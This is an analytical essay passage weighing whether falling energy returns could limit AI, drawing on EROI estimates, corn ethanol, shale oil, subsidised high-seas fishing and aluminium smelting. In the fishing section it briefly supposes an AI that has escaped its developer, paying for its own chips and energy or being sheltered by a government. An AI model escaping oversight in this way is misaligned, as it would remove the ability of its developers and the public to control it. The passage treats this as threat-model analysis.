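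Ahmed's case for renewables is weaker where he infers a rising EROI from the falling price of solar panels. Ahmed says Hagens infers a falling EROI from a recent rise of about 30 percent in wind turbine costs. Neither inference is reliable, because prices also change with wages, interest rates and profit margins. Direct estimates of EROI, such as Zenon's, are better evidence.

Another dispute is about timescales. In *Two Murphys, Part 1* (2026), Tom Murphy, a physicist who thinks modern civilisation cannot last, introduces his conversation from 2023 and 2024 with Dave Murphy, the energy researcher who led the 2022 review. In the second part, Dave recalls that he once expected oil shortages soon after 2007, but US production boomed instead. He now thinks the EROI of oil "was never really that high" and that renewables do better. He expects a long period of alternating growth and stagnation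 while the energy system changes.

In his reply, Tom does not dispute the EROI figures. He argues that a prediction that has not come true yet still may, and he prefers to think in centuries or millennia. On that scale, he expects the depletion of ores, soils and aquifers and the loss of wildlife to bring down industrial society, whatever its energy source. He may be right, but a collapse in the 2200s would not protect us from an AI built in the 2030s.

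### The minimum a complex society needs

If a society cannot function below some minimum EROI, the argument depends on how high that minimum is. In *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (2025), the economist Derek Lemoine lists four published estimates: 5, about 10, 11, and a range from 1.1 to 15.

Charles Hall and colleagues reached the estimate of 5 in 2009. They started from the EROI of about 3 needed for the physical chain from well to truck, described earlier, and added a margin for things like schools and hospitals. The size of that margin is a judgement. Florian Fizaine and Victor Court derived the estimate of 11 in 2016 from statistics on US growth. They found that the economy tended to stop growing when spending on primary energy exceeded about 11 percent of GDP, and converted that share into an EROI. Their estimate is a minimum for growth at the energy efficiency of the time, and a society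 could survive below it. The range of 1.1 to 15 comes from a mathematical model by Adam Brandt and is so wide that it hardly counts as a threshold.

Ahmed objects that such minimums are probably too high because they derive from fossil fuel figures measured at the point of extraction. The measurements support him, since delivered fossil energy already has an EROI of 8.5, below two of the four estimates, yet the world is building data centres at record speed. Those two minimums are either wrong or apply to energy measured at a different point, so comparing them with the delivered figures does not show that collapse is near.

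### Which energy sources can sustain growth

Lemoine also offers a model of how energy affects growth. It is a standard growth model, in which workers and machines produce the economy's output, with energy added as a third input. Lemoine then holds technology fixed, so that any growth has to come from the energy source itself. The outcome depends on how people obtain the energy:

| Type of source | Example | Output per person without technical progress |
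|---|---|---|
| Harvested | wood | falls, because the population grows but the land does not |
| Mined | coal | holds steady, because more miners and machines can always extract more |
| Tapped | oil | holds steady, or falls if each well yields too little energy |
| Manufactured | solar panels | holds steady, falls, or grows |

Only manufactured energy sources, such as solar panels, can drive growth, because factories can use the energy from existing panels to make more panels without running out of deposits. This growth requires either that energy can replace workers and machines in panel factories or that robots make both the panels and more robots. The energy put into production must also yield enough new energy. If it doesn't, and the factories cannot run without energy, output per person declines, as it does in an economy with poor oil wells.

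The threshold for avoiding that decline is an EROI of 1 plus the rate of population growth, or 1.01 if the population grows by 1 percent a year. This looks absurdly low beside estimates of 5 or 11, but Lemoine defines the ratio differently. In yearly terms:

EROI = (energy invested + yearly increase in energy supply) ÷ energy invested

The increase is whatever remains after replacing worn-out wells or panels, so an economy that only replaces them has a ratio of 1. To keep up with a population that grows by 1 percent a year, supply must grow at the same rate. An economy that does this by investing a tenth of its energy has a ratio of 1.10, while one that has to invest all of its energy has a ratio of 1.01 and nothing left for other uses. The threshold is therefore the point at which investment takes all of the energy, and the other estimates are of how far above it a society needs to stay.

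Output per person can fall even while EROI is above the threshold, because the threshold applies to steady long-run growth. In Lemoine's simulation of an oil economy with poor wells, output per person declines while EROI is above 1.01, though only by about 0.03 percent a year for much of the period. At that rate, a 9 percent loss would take three centuries. A falling ratio isn't always a bad sign, either. In one solar simulation, EROI drops to about 1.05 because energy has become so plentiful that producers use it lavishly. The model shows that a move to solar power need not cause a decline, but it can't be used to predict when a decline would occur. It leaves out banks, wars and trade disputes, and Lemoine's December 2025 draft describes the quantitative analysis as still in progress.

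### From a poorer society to AI

Even if net energy does fall sharply despite this evidence, AI would need only a small part of what remained. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in 2025. If electricity makes up about 21 percent of primary energy, as *Crown Joule* states, that is roughly 0.02 to 0.06 percent of primary energy. Suppose AI's share has since grown tenfold, to at most 0.6 percent, and the world's EROI then falls from 5 to 2. Of every 100 gross units of energy, 50 would be left for society, and AI would need at most 0.6.

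AI companies could also outbid most other users for electricity. By Cannell's figures, a million GPUs cost over $100 billion and draw about a gigawatt. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that power costs about $0.9 billion a year. If the price tripled, the owner would pay another $1.8 billion, still little compared with the cost of the hardware. Many households and factories would have to cut back long before the price tripled. Hagens agrees on this point, and says AI is already pricing others out of energy, water and land.

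AI companies could not always outbid other buyers for energy. In a deep depression, they would lose customers and investors, and governments might ration electricity to protect hospitals and food production. But governments might also protect AI. Hagens speculates that heavily indebted states see AI as their last chance to grow enough to stay solvent, which would make them less willing to give it up as resources ran short.

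An energy decline severe enough to halt AI would also do terrible harm elsewhere. The energy-descent post cites an estimate that 4 billion people are alive because of fertiliser made with natural gas. Those people would be in danger well before an energy shortage forced the last data centres to close.

The timing also counts against the argument. According to the post, oil will decline before 2040 and the wider consequences will follow over decades. In Hagens's summary, Amodei considers it plausible that AI will match top experts in many fields within one to two years of early 2026, and highly plausible within three. Even if his estimate is ten years too early, such systems could arrive before an energy descent had gone far.

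### Whether supply chains would fail first

Proponents can reply that AI's small share of energy use does not matter, because AI depends on a world economy that could break down long before the power runs out. The post warns that the financial system, which relies on growth, might crash suddenly, and that countries might stop exporting scarce resources. Chipmaking needs specialised machines and pure materials from many countries, so a loss of credit or trade could halt it while electricity was still plentiful. Hagens similarly calls the whole system complex and fragile.

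This is a more plausible way for an energy decline to hold back AI than a power shortage in data centres. A sudden rise in oil prices or a war over oil fields might be enough to cause it even if EROI stayed well above 2, so EROI is a poor early indicator of it. The main limit on AI would then be the supply of chips or credit, which governments that valued AI highly would try to restore.

An interruption in chipmaking would also leave existing chips running. Developers would struggle to train much larger models, but anyone with a trained model and working hardware could keep running it, and better software could make each chip more productive. The stock of chips would shrink only as they wore out, so the interruption would have to last for years to greatly reduce AI. Any dangerous systems that already existed when it began could act during those years.

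## Corn ethanol and shale oil

Two American fuels show that energy return and profit are only loosely connected. Corn ethanol provides little more energy than it takes to produce, and by some estimates less. Yet US output has grown about tenfold since 2000, and distilleries have mostly made money. Shale oil returns several times the energy invested, but the companies that drilled for it in the 2010s spent about $300 billion more than they earned.

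### Whether corn ethanol yields any net energy

Distilleries ferment the starch in corn kernels into ethanol, an alcohol that fuel companies blend into petrol. Farmers need diesel to grow the corn, and fertiliser made from natural gas. The distilleries burn more gas to boil off the alcohol, and use about two thirds of all the energy used to make ethanol.

In 2005, David Pimentel and Tad Patzek concluded that growing corn and turning it into ethanol takes more energy than the ethanol contains. Hammerschlag (2006), in *Ethanol's Energy Return on Investment*, put their study and five others on a common basis. Theirs had an EROI of 0.84, and the others ranged from 1.29 to 1.65. A litre of ethanol contains 23.6 megajoules. Pimentel and Patzek counted 30.1 megajoules of inputs per litre, whereas Kim and Dale, also in 2005, counted 19.3. Hammerschlag found no single cause for the high figure. Pimentel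 and Patzek assumed high energy use for fertiliser and distilling, and they included the energy used to manufacture equipment and the energy that labourers use in their own lives.

They also gave little credit for by-products. Fermentation uses up only the starch, and distilleries sell most of what remains as cattle feed, called distillers' grains. Analysts therefore assign part of the energy input to the feed. Pimentel and Patzek assigned it 7 percent, and Kim and Dale 25 percent. Applying each share to both sets of inputs shows how much this choice matters:

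| Inputs counted | EROI with no by-product credit | With a 7% credit | With a 25% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and Patzek: 30.1 MJ per litre | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Kim and Dale: 19.3 MJ per litre | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.62 |

With the larger credit, even Pimentel and Patzek's inputs give a small surplus. Kim and Dale's inputs give a surplus without any credit, so the credit determines whether there is a surplus only if one accepts the higher input figures.

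Farrell and colleagues (2006), in *Ethanol Can Contribute to Energy and Environmental Goals*, objected that the studies with negative results had ignored by-products and used some obsolete data. "Ignored" is a little strong, since by-products had been given a credit of 7 percent, but the size of that credit was in dispute. Charles Hall later wrote *Seeking to Understand the Reasons for Different Energy Return on Investment (EROI) Estimates* (2011) with two of the rivals, Dale and Pimentel. They attribute about half of the gap between the two results to by-products, a third to the energy figures used for inputs such as fertiliser, and another 15 percent to Pimentel and Patzek's longer list of inputs.

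The co-authors still disagreed about the right credit. Distillers' grains mostly replace soybean meal, so the credit should reflect the energy needed to produce that meal. Pimentel counted the energy needed to grow the soybeans. Dale replied that cattle eat processed meal, and that mills use a lot of energy to heat the beans and extract the oil with a solvent. Dale seems to be right, provided the grains do replace meal. Patzek would give no credit, because he thinks the leftovers should go back to the fields to maintain the soil.

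Dave Murphy, Hall and Bobby Powers concluded that nobody could tell whether corn ethanol yielded an energy surplus. Murphy describes their work in *New perspectives on the energy return on (energy) investment (EROI) of corn ethanol* (2010), on the website Resilience. Five leading studies gave an average EROI of 1.07, plus or minus 0.2. County ratios ranged from 0.36 in southern Texas to 1.18 in Nebraska. In his second Resilience article, Murphy reports that removing the by-product credit lowers the average to 0.91, while the most generous credit raises it to 1.17. The team calculated that only about 5 percent of 31.6 billion litres of ethanol was net energy.

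The margin of error has limited value because the five studies differ mainly in what they include, and averaging their results does not show what should be included. The studies also date from 1997 to 2006, and the industry has since become more efficient.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has published steadily higher estimates. *Estimating the Net Energy Balance of Corn Ethanol* (Shapouri, Duffield and Graboski, 1995) put the ratio at 1.24, and Shapouri, Duffield and Wang (2002) raised it to 1.34. *2015 Energy Balance for the Corn-Ethanol Industry* (Gallagher, Yee and Baumes, 2016) describes a "substantial net energy gain by 2008". A summary by EESI (2016), a policy institute, gives that report's national average as about 2, with ratios of up to 4 in parts of the Midwest. The Renewable Fuels Association, the industry's trade group, reported 2.6 to 2.8 in *RFA Analysis Finds Improvement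 of Corn Ethanol Net Energy Balance* (2016).

Part of this improvement is real. Shapouri, Gallagher and colleagues found in *2008 Energy Balance for the Corn-Ethanol Industry* that the energy needed to grow a bushel of corn fell by 37 percent between 1996 and 2005. But their highest ratio for a conventionally fueled distillery, 2.29, also depends on a generous by-product credit. The credit subtracts from the energy input the heat used to dry the feed, as estimated by an engineering model. An estimate based on a survey of 16 distilleries gives a smaller credit and a ratio of 1.87. Without any credit for drying, the ratio is 1.42. That figure still counts only two thirds of the energy used to grow the corn, on the grounds that starch makes up two thirds of the kernel. Counting all of it lowers the ratio to 1.30.

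A modern distillery therefore probably yields a modest energy surplus, whichever credit one uses. A ratio between 1.3 and 2.3 leaves 23 to 57 percent of gross output for other uses. Aramendia and colleagues found that the equivalent share for delivered fossil energy is 88 percent.

Ethanol also saves more oil than these ratios suggest, because most of the energy used to make it comes from gas, coal and electricity. In two of the studies Hammerschlag reviewed, driving on ethanol used 84 and 94 percent less crude oil than driving the same distance on petrol. Making ethanol is partly a way to turn natural gas into motor fuel, which can be worthwhile even at an EROI near 1 if gas is cheap and petrol is expensive.

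### Who pays for ethanol

Two groups of critics answered Farrell's paper in letters to *Science*. *Energy Returns on Ethanol Production* (Cleveland, Hall and Herendeen, 2006) called corn ethanol "too marginal to survive without heavy economic subsidy". The government later withdrew one of the industry's two main supports, which tested part of this claim.

The US government supported corn ethanol with a tax credit and a mandate. Until the end of 2011, the Treasury gave fuel companies 45 cents for each gallon of ethanol they blended into petrol, or about $6 billion a year. The mandate, which Congress created in 2005 and enlarged in 2007, requires refiners and fuel importers to ensure that a certain volume of renewable fuel reaches the market each year. Each gallon of ethanol comes with a tradable credit, and refiners must hand in enough credits to cover their share. Those that blend too little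 buy credits from others. Distilleries thus receive more for their fuel than they otherwise might, and refiners pass on as much of the cost as they can to drivers.

The mandate stayed when the tax credit ended. Figures from the US Energy Information Administration fill the gaps in the table between those from Hammerschlag for 2000 and 2004 and from farmdoc daily (2016), an agricultural economics site at the University of Illinois, for 2015:

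| Year | US ethanol output (billion gallons) | Main federal support |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.6 | tax relief |
| 2004 | 3.4 | tax relief |
| 2011 | 13.9 | tax credit and mandate |
| 2012 | 13.2 | mandate |
| 2013 | 13.3 | mandate |
| 2014 | 14.3 | mandate |
| 2015 | 14.8 | mandate |
| 2024 | 16.2 | mandate |

Losing a subsidy worth billions of dollars a year did the ethanol industry no lasting harm. Output fell by 5 percent in 2012, but a severe drought also drove corn prices to a record that year. By 2014, output had passed its 2011 level.

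The most likely explanation is that the end of the tax credit mainly moved the cost from taxpayers to refiners and motorists, because refiners still had to meet the mandate. How much ethanol refiners would buy without a mandate is less certain. They value it for raising the octane rating of petrol, and when oil was near $100 a barrel in 2012 and 2013, ethanol was often cheaper than petrol. The Fueling American Jobs Coalition, which speaks for refiners and has an interest in opposing higher mandates, points out that ethanol blending held steady in 2018, when the government exempted small refineries without making others cover the difference. If the coalition is right, much of the demand no longer depended on the mandate, and Cleveland and colleagues' claim had become less true than when they wrote it.

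Ethanol has also been a decent investment. farmdoc daily estimated that a representative distillery returned an average of 9.8 percent a year to its owners from 2007 to 2015, compared with 8.3 percent for the US stock market, and that its returns varied somewhat less. Investors can therefore do well from a fuel with a very low energy return. But the mandate supported ethanol throughout this period, and the tax credit did for over half of it, so these returns don't show that ethanol would be profitable without government support.

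The mandate continues, and the government is enlarging it. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026) sets a total of 26.81 billion credits for 2026, each equal to a gallon of ethanol. That includes about a billion credits to make up for part of the exemptions given to small refineries in earlier years. Before this addition, conventional fuel, which is mostly corn ethanol, could fill up to 15 billion gallons of the total. EPA expects the supply of conventional fuel to fall short of that and other biofuels to fill the gap (*Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program Standards for 2026 and 2027*, 2026). Distilleries make more than 15 billion gallons of ethanol but export some of it.

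In late August 2026, the EPA fully or partly exempted another 29 small refineries from their 2025 obligations. This removed 1.76 billion credits, 770 million more than the agency had allowed for. AgWired's *EPA Proposes Full SRE Volume Reallocation* (2026) reports that on 13 October the agency proposed adding the whole excess to the obligations for 2026 and 2027, or for 2027 alone. Comments closed on 4 December.

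In AgriNews' *EPA proposes reallocation of SRE volumes* (2026), the refiners' coalition says that the mandate adds 30 to 40 cents to a gallon of fuel, while the Renewable Fuels Association answers that refiners are making record profits. The coalition's figure covers every fuel in the programme, including diesel made from soybean oil, so it overstates what motorists pay for corn ethanol. Taxpayers are also subsidising ethanol again. Since 2025, producers of low-emission fuels have been able to claim a tax credit of up to $1 a gallon, which Congress has extended to the end of 2029. The amount depends on the fuel's estimated emissions, and most corn ethanol earns far less than the maximum. Neither the mandate nor the tax credit pays producers for net energy.

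### Shale oil

Shale oil is trapped in rock too dense for it to flow. Companies drill down and then sideways through the rock, and pump in water and sand at high pressure to crack it open. (Oil shale is a different resource, a rock that has to be heated before it yields any oil, and its energy return is much lower.)

Fracking uses a lot of steel, sand and diesel, but a good well yields many times the energy put into it. In 2015, Adam Brandt and colleagues modelled several thousand wells in North Dakota's Bakken field and put the typical EROI at roughly 30, measured at the well. King and Hall's conversion from dollars to energy suggests a much lower EROI of 5 for a company that spends $61 on each barrel. Their conversion includes services and equipment that a model of a well may leave out, but it also counts payments for land and interest, which use little energy. The true ratio probably lies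 between the two. Even an EROI of 5 leaves a larger share of net energy than the USDA's national average for ethanol.

US oil production rose from 5.5 million barrels a day in 2010 to 12.3 million in 2019, mostly because of shale. But the consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2020 that the shale industry had spent $300 billion more than it took in since 2010. A growing company can spend more than it takes in without making a loss, because it pays for its wells before they earn anything. But the shale companies also wrote off more than $450 billion of invested capital, and over 190 of them went bankrupt.

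By King and Hall's method, the EROI a company needs to break even rises as the oil price falls:

| Oil price per barrel | EROI needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 | 3 |
| $61 | 5 |
| $30 | 10 |

A well with an EROI of 5 would have made a profit in mid-2014, when oil cost more than $100 a barrel, and a heavy loss in early 2016, when it cost less than $30. Shale companies helped cause the price drop by producing so much oil.

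Shale companies could keep drilling because investors and banks covered the shortfall. Interest rates were close to zero for much of the decade, and investors seeking higher returns bought the companies' bonds and new shares. Banks lent against the estimated value of oil still in the ground. Shareholders rewarded growth in output, and many companies tied executives' bonuses to it. Stopping was also difficult because a shale well loses most of its initial flow within the first year or two. A company that stopped drilling would soon have had less oil to sell and less income to repay its debts.

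Investors lost patience gradually. Many invested more after the crash of 2014 to 2016, expecting cheaper drilling and higher prices to bring profits. By 2018 and 2019, shareholders were demanding dividends instead of growth, and weaker companies struggled to sell new shares or bonds. Then the pandemic cut demand so sharply that the main US oil price fell below zero on 20 April 2020. Whiting Petroleum and Chesapeake Energy, two of the best-known shale companies, filed for bankruptcy that year.

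The industry survived, although it grew more slowly. Average US oil production fell to 11.3 million barrels a day in 2020 and stayed there in 2021. When prices recovered, companies limited drilling and paid much of the cash to shareholders. Output reached new records from 2023 onwards, but grew by only about 0.3 million barrels a day in 2024, compared with 1.6 million in 2018. Large companies have bought many of the smaller ones. ExxonMobil, for example, bought Pioneer Natural Resources for about $60 billion. Profits still depend on the oil price. In a 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, companies said they needed an average of about $65 a barrel to drill a new well profitably, which was close to the market price that year.

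Shale oil wells usually kept producing even when the companies that owned them went bankrupt and investors lost their money. Once a well has been drilled, it costs little to run, so creditors gain more by letting it produce than by closing it.

### The larger economy behind both fuels

Corn ethanol survived its low energy return because motorists and taxpayers helped pay for it. Shale oil had a much higher energy return but was still unprofitable, and drilling slowed because too few investors were willing to fund it. Predicting whether an energy-hungry activity will continue therefore requires knowing who is paying for it and how long they will keep paying. Investors may lose patience within a few years, whereas the ethanol mandate has lasted two decades with the backing of farmers and their representatives in Congress.

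However, both industries operate in an economy with plenty of surplus energy from other sources. Oil and gas run the tractors, fertiliser plants and distilleries that produce ethanol, and also support the motorists who pay for it. By most estimates, corn ethanol falls short of the EROI of about 3 that Hall and colleagues think a transport system needs, so other fuels have to make up the difference.

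Cleveland and colleagues calculate how much energy the US economy would have to invest if it ran on corn ethanol. The economy received about 90 quads of net energy a year (a quad is roughly an exajoule, or 10¹⁸ joules) and invested about 10 quads to get it. Getting the same 90 quads from corn ethanol, with an EROI of 1.2 to 1.6, would take 145 to 500 quads. A subsidy could not fix this, because it only moves energy or money from one part of the economy to another, and there would be almost nothing to move.

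Land would run out even sooner. In the other letter to *Science*, Nate Hagens and two colleagues use an ethanol yield of 360 gallons an acre. At an EROI of 1.2, only 60 of those gallons are net energy, and planting all of Iowa with corn would replace about five days of US petrol use. At the USDA's more recent ratio of 2.1, it would replace about 16 days.

Like an ethanol distillery, an AI system that buys electricity from a grid can keep running as long as someone pays the bill and the rest of the economy has energy to spare. But a source with ethanol's energy return would be of little use to an AI that had to power its own mines and factories.

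## Fishing on the high seas

Corn ethanol and shale oil are fuels, so people expect them to yield energy. Fishing, like AI, uses energy to produce something else. Boats that fish far from home burn a lot of diesel, and many would lose money if they had to pay all their own costs.

### Fuel burned and food landed

Tyedmers, Watson and Pauly (2005), in *Fueling Global Fishing Fleets*, estimated that the world's fishing boats burned almost 50 billion litres of fuel in 2000 to land just over 80 million tonnes of fish and shellfish, or about 620 litres a tonne. The fuel amounted to 1.2 percent of world oil consumption, as much as the Netherlands used. They based the estimate on data from more than 250 fisheries and a map of where boats made their catches that year.

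The fuel contained 12.5 times as much energy as the edible protein in the catch. As an energy source, fish would therefore have an EROI of about 0.08, a tenth of even Pimentel and Patzek's figure for corn ethanol. The estimate for fish leaves out their fat, which would raise the EROI, and the energy used to build the boats, which would lower it. A low EROI doesn't stop people from buying tuna, because they don't buy it for its energy.

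*Fuel consumption of global fishing fleets*, a later review of all the available records, gives a median of 639 litres of fuel a tonne since 1990, but individual fisheries differ by several orders of magnitude. Fleets that net small schooling fish, such as sardines, are among the world's most efficient producers of animal protein, while those that catch crustaceans, such as lobsters, are among the least efficient.

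### Estimating profits from satellite tracks

The high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, cover 64 percent of the ocean's surface but supply only about 6 percent of the world's catch. Companies that fish there rarely publish their accounts, so *The economics of fishing the high seas* (Sala, Mayorga and colleagues, 2018) estimated their profits from the movements of their boats.

Many large fishing boats carry transponders that broadcast their position. The organisation Global Fishing Watch collects these signals, and its software infers from a boat's movements when it is fishing. Sala and colleagues found at least 3,620 fishing boats on the high seas in 2016. China, Taiwan, Japan, Indonesia, Spain and South Korea accounted for 77 percent of them. For each boat, they calculated:

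fuel cost = hours × engine power × load × fuel used per kilowatt-hour × fuel price

An engine's load is the share of its full power that it is using. In their formula, load depends on the cube of the boat's speed, and it is about 29 percent at half the boat's design speed, compared with 90 percent at design speed. A trawler moves slowly while fishing but has to drag a heavy net, so they set its load at 75 percent.

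They calculated labour costs by multiplying days at sea by the daily cost of a crew. Pay is poorly documented, so they made two estimates. The higher one mostly extends figures from the EU, Japan, South Korea and Chile to other fleets, and the lower one uses less reliable reports of what the lowest-paid crews earn. They then scaled up the sum of fuel and labour costs to cover other costs, such as repairs.

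Revenue came from estimates of each country's catch in 2014 and the price of each kind of fish. For subsidies, Sala and colleagues assumed that high-seas boats receive as much per dollar of fish as the rest of their country's industrial fleet. The results for 2014, in millions of dollars, were:

| Fleet | Revenue | Profit without subsidies | Subsidies | Profit with subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
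| All countries | 7,656 | −364 to 1,428 | 4,185 | 3,821 to 5,613 |
| China | 1,624 | −418 to 60 | 418 | 1 to 479 |
| Taiwan | 983 | −237 to −65 | 244 | 6 to 179 |
| Japan | 816 | 177 | 841 | 1,018 |
| Spain | 637 | 145 to 203 | 603 | 749 to 807 |
| South Korea | 807 | 202 to 254 | 409 | 612 to 664 |

Governments added about 55 cents in subsidies for every dollar of fish sold. That may be an overestimate, because Japan's subsidies exceed its fleet's revenue and Spain's exceed its fleet's costs, which suggests that some of the money never reached high-seas boats. Excluding those two countries, subsidies still total $2.7 billion, while the remaining fleets would have made at most about $1 billion without subsidies.

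Profits also depend on the type of fishing. Boats that fish for tuna with long lines or large encircling nets mostly make money without subsidies. Squid boats and deep-sea trawlers generally do not. Before subsidies, estimated yearly losses are up to $345 million for squid boats and $230 million for trawlers. About a third of national trawling operations appeared to lose money even with subsidies. Sala and colleagues suggest that companies might continue because they catch more than they report, make their profits in coastal waters, or receive aid that the study missed. In the first two cases, the fishing would be more profitable than it looks.

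### Who pays for unprofitable fishing

Taxpayers cover part of the cost, and badly paid crews cover another part. Sala and colleagues show how much each contributes by calculating what share of the fished area would lose money under different assumptions:

| Crew pay | Subsidies | Share of fished area that loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate | yes | 19% |
| Higher estimate | yes | 30% |
| Higher estimate | no | 54% |

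Higher pay adds 11 percentage points, and ending the subsidies adds another 24. These increases might differ if the subsidies ended first, but the subsidies also appear larger in dollars. The study's high and low estimates of total cost are $1.8 billion apart, and labour accounts for 68 percent of the uncertainty. Cheap labour is therefore worth about $1.2 billion, less than a third of the subsidies.

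China is an exception. Its two cost estimates differ by $478 million, mainly because of labour costs, and this difference is slightly more than its $418 million in subsidies. The Chinese fleet would make a small profit without subsidies at the lower pay estimate, but at the higher one it breaks even only because of them.

Some crews receive less than the lower estimate. Investigators have documented forced labour on some distant-water boats. Sala and colleagues calculate that cutting pay to 20 percent below their lower estimate would raise their highest profit figure by 26 percent, or about $370 million. Boats can stay at sea for months or years because tankers refuel them and refrigerated ships collect their catch. This saves the cost of returning to port and makes it hard for a mistreated crew member to leave.

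No one owns the fish on the high seas, so a company that catches too many bears only a small part of the loss from depleted stocks. The rest falls on other fishers and anyone who wants fish in future. The study's profit figures leave out this externality, which could be larger than the subsidies. According to *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2026), published by South Africa's deep-sea trawling association (SADSTIA), 35.5 percent of the world's fish stocks were overfished in 2021, up from 10 percent in 1974. Those figures include coastal waters, and subsidies are only one of the causes of overfishing.

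Subsidies can keep boats working in a fishery that is already in trouble. Sala and colleagues found that Chinese squid boats made money only off Peru, and only with subsidies. In February 2026, World Fishing reported that the Environmental Justice Foundation, a campaign group, had warned that the Southeast Pacific squid fishery was nearing crisis (*EJF warns Southeast Pacific squid fishery is nearing crisis*).

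### What happens when fuel prices rise

Many fisheries use so much fuel that they are "highly vulnerable" to changes in oil prices, according to a report from ISSF, a tuna conservation foundation. Higher prices reduce their profits, but large boats hardly cut their fuel use in the short run. Sala and colleagues use an earlier estimate that a 10 percent rise in the price of fuel reduces large industrial fleets' fuel use by only 0.6 percent. The owners have already paid for their boats, so a trip can be worth making as long as it earns more than the trip itself costs.

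By the study's figures, a 10 percent change in the fuel price changes total costs by 7 percent. The 7 percent figure is probably too high, because the method scales other costs with fuel, so more expensive diesel also raises the estimate for repairs. Even at that rate, fuel prices would have had to be about 70 to 130 percent higher than in 2014 to eliminate the combined profits of the subsidised fleets, assuming fish prices stayed the same. Without subsidies, a rise of about a third would have been enough, even with the lower estimate of costs.

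Governments have also increased their support when fuel prices rose. In July 2008, when oil reached a record price, about 200,000 Japanese boats stayed in port for a day in protest. The Japanese government then offered to cover most of the increase in fuel costs for fishers who cut their consumption, and the EU approved emergency aid for its fleets. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised prices again, the EU allowed its members to compensate fishing companies for the extra cost.

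The 2026 war between the United States and Iran caused another shock. At its peak, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz diverted or blocked about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil (The Maritime Executive, *How the Hormuz Shutdown Shock Hit Africa's Economy*, 2026). By October, US fishing boats were paying about $6 a gallon for diesel, up from less than $4 a year earlier, and some could not afford to leave port (Fortune, *Diesel prices are so high that commercial fishermen sometimes can't even afford*, 2026). In Hawaii, where many boats catch tuna with long lines, the price reached a record $7.29 (Southern Fried Science, *The Trump Administration's War in Iran Is Harming Fishermen in Hawaii*, 2026). Whittaker's *Coastal tuna fishery flounders under high fuel prices* (2026) describes an albacore season with fewer fishermen than usual.

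Fishing boats burn a world average of 620 litres of fuel per tonne of fish, so a rise of $2 a gallon adds about $330 to the cost of catching a tonne. The average high-seas catch sold for about $1,740 a tonne in 2014, so that increase could easily turn a profit into a loss. But these reports cover only American boats, many of which fish near the coast. Chinese, Taiwanese and Spanish fleets may have fared better if their governments covered more of the increase.

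### What the WTO agreement restricts

Governments give their fishing industries about $35 billion a year, according to Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026). Researchers class more than $22 billion of this as harmful, because it helps fleets to fish more than they otherwise would. After two decades of talks, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed in 2022 to restrict some of these subsidies, and the agreement came into force on 15 September 2025. The text, in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2023), bans subsidies for:

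- boats and operators that a coastal state, the boat's own flag state or a regional fisheries body has found to be fishing illegally or without reporting or regulation;
- fishing for overfished stocks, unless the subsidies or other measures aim to rebuild them;
- fishing in waters outside both national jurisdiction and the competence of a relevant regional fisheries body.

Each ban has a large gap. The agreement does not oblige any government to investigate illegal fishing, and a government can keep subsidising fishing for an overfished stock if it has a plan to rebuild the stock. Third World Network, an advocacy group, argues that the ban on subsidies for unregulated waters has little effect because regional bodies already cover every part of the high seas. This may be too sweeping, because although tuna commissions cover nearly the whole ocean, no regional body manages the squid off Argentina.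 The ban might apply there, depending on how members interpret "relevant".

The agreement does not generally restrict subsidies for fuel, gear or boatbuilding, as an Indian government statement noted in explaining why India accepted the agreement in July 2026 (quoted in Prokerala's *India's WTO fisheries ratification a pragmatic step*, 2026). A Chinese or Spanish company with a clean record can therefore still receive subsidized fuel to catch tuna from a healthy stock on the high seas. The agreement also excludes payments between governments for access to coastal waters.

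WTO members are negotiating a second agreement on subsidies that enlarge fleets. Mongabay reported in April 2026 that the United States, India and Indonesia were blocking the draft. Subsidies for distant-water fishing could become a major issue when full negotiations restart in 2027, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026). The existing bans will lapse if members have not adopted fuller rules by September 2029, unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise.

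### How far the comparison with AI holds

High-seas fishing shows that governments may support an energy-intensive industry for decades, even when much of it would lose money without that support. Food security is a weak justification, since the tuna and squid caught there mostly go to buyers in rich countries. Sala and colleagues suggest that some governments have strategic reasons instead, and cite studies of Chinese and Russian fishing in the Antarctic. A government that considered AI vital to its security would have a much stronger reason to pay for its electricity.

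An AI that had escaped its developer and was running without human help would normally have no such sponsor. It would be more like a fishing company that receives no subsidies and has to pay its crew properly. By the study's estimates, such a company could still make money in 46 percent of the area now fished but would have to leave the rest. Losing a sponsor might likewise restrict an AI to its most profitable work without shutting it down.

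Energy is also a much larger share of costs for fishing than for AI. In Sala and colleagues' model, fuel makes up about 70 percent of the combined cost of fuel and labour. By Cannell's figures, electricity makes up less than 5 percent of the combined cost of chips and power if the chips last five years. So a rise in energy prices that kept a fishing boat in port would make little difference to an AI that had to pay for its own chips.

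A government might also shelter an escaped AI that it found useful, as some countries let ships with a record of abuses sail under their flag. The AI would then have a sponsor again, so the price of energy would matter even less.

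## Aluminium smelting

Corn ethanol, shale oil and high-seas fishing have all survived, so studying only them would make energy look like a weaker limit than it is. Such a sample leaves out industries that disappeared because they couldn't bear their energy costs, a mistake called survivorship bias. Aluminium smelting is a useful check because high electricity prices have closed many smelters.

### Why smelters need cheap electricity

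Smelters make aluminium from alumina, a powdered compound of aluminium and oxygen. They dissolve it in molten salt at about 960°C and run an electric current through the mixture. The oxygen combines with the carbon blocks that carry the current into the salt, and liquid aluminium collects at the bottom of the cell.

Chemistry determines how much current this takes. Each aluminium atom needs three electrons, which works out at 2.98 million ampere-hours per tonne, and the cells run at a little over 4 volts:

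2.98 million ampere-hours × 4.2 volts ≈ 12.5 megawatt-hours per tonne

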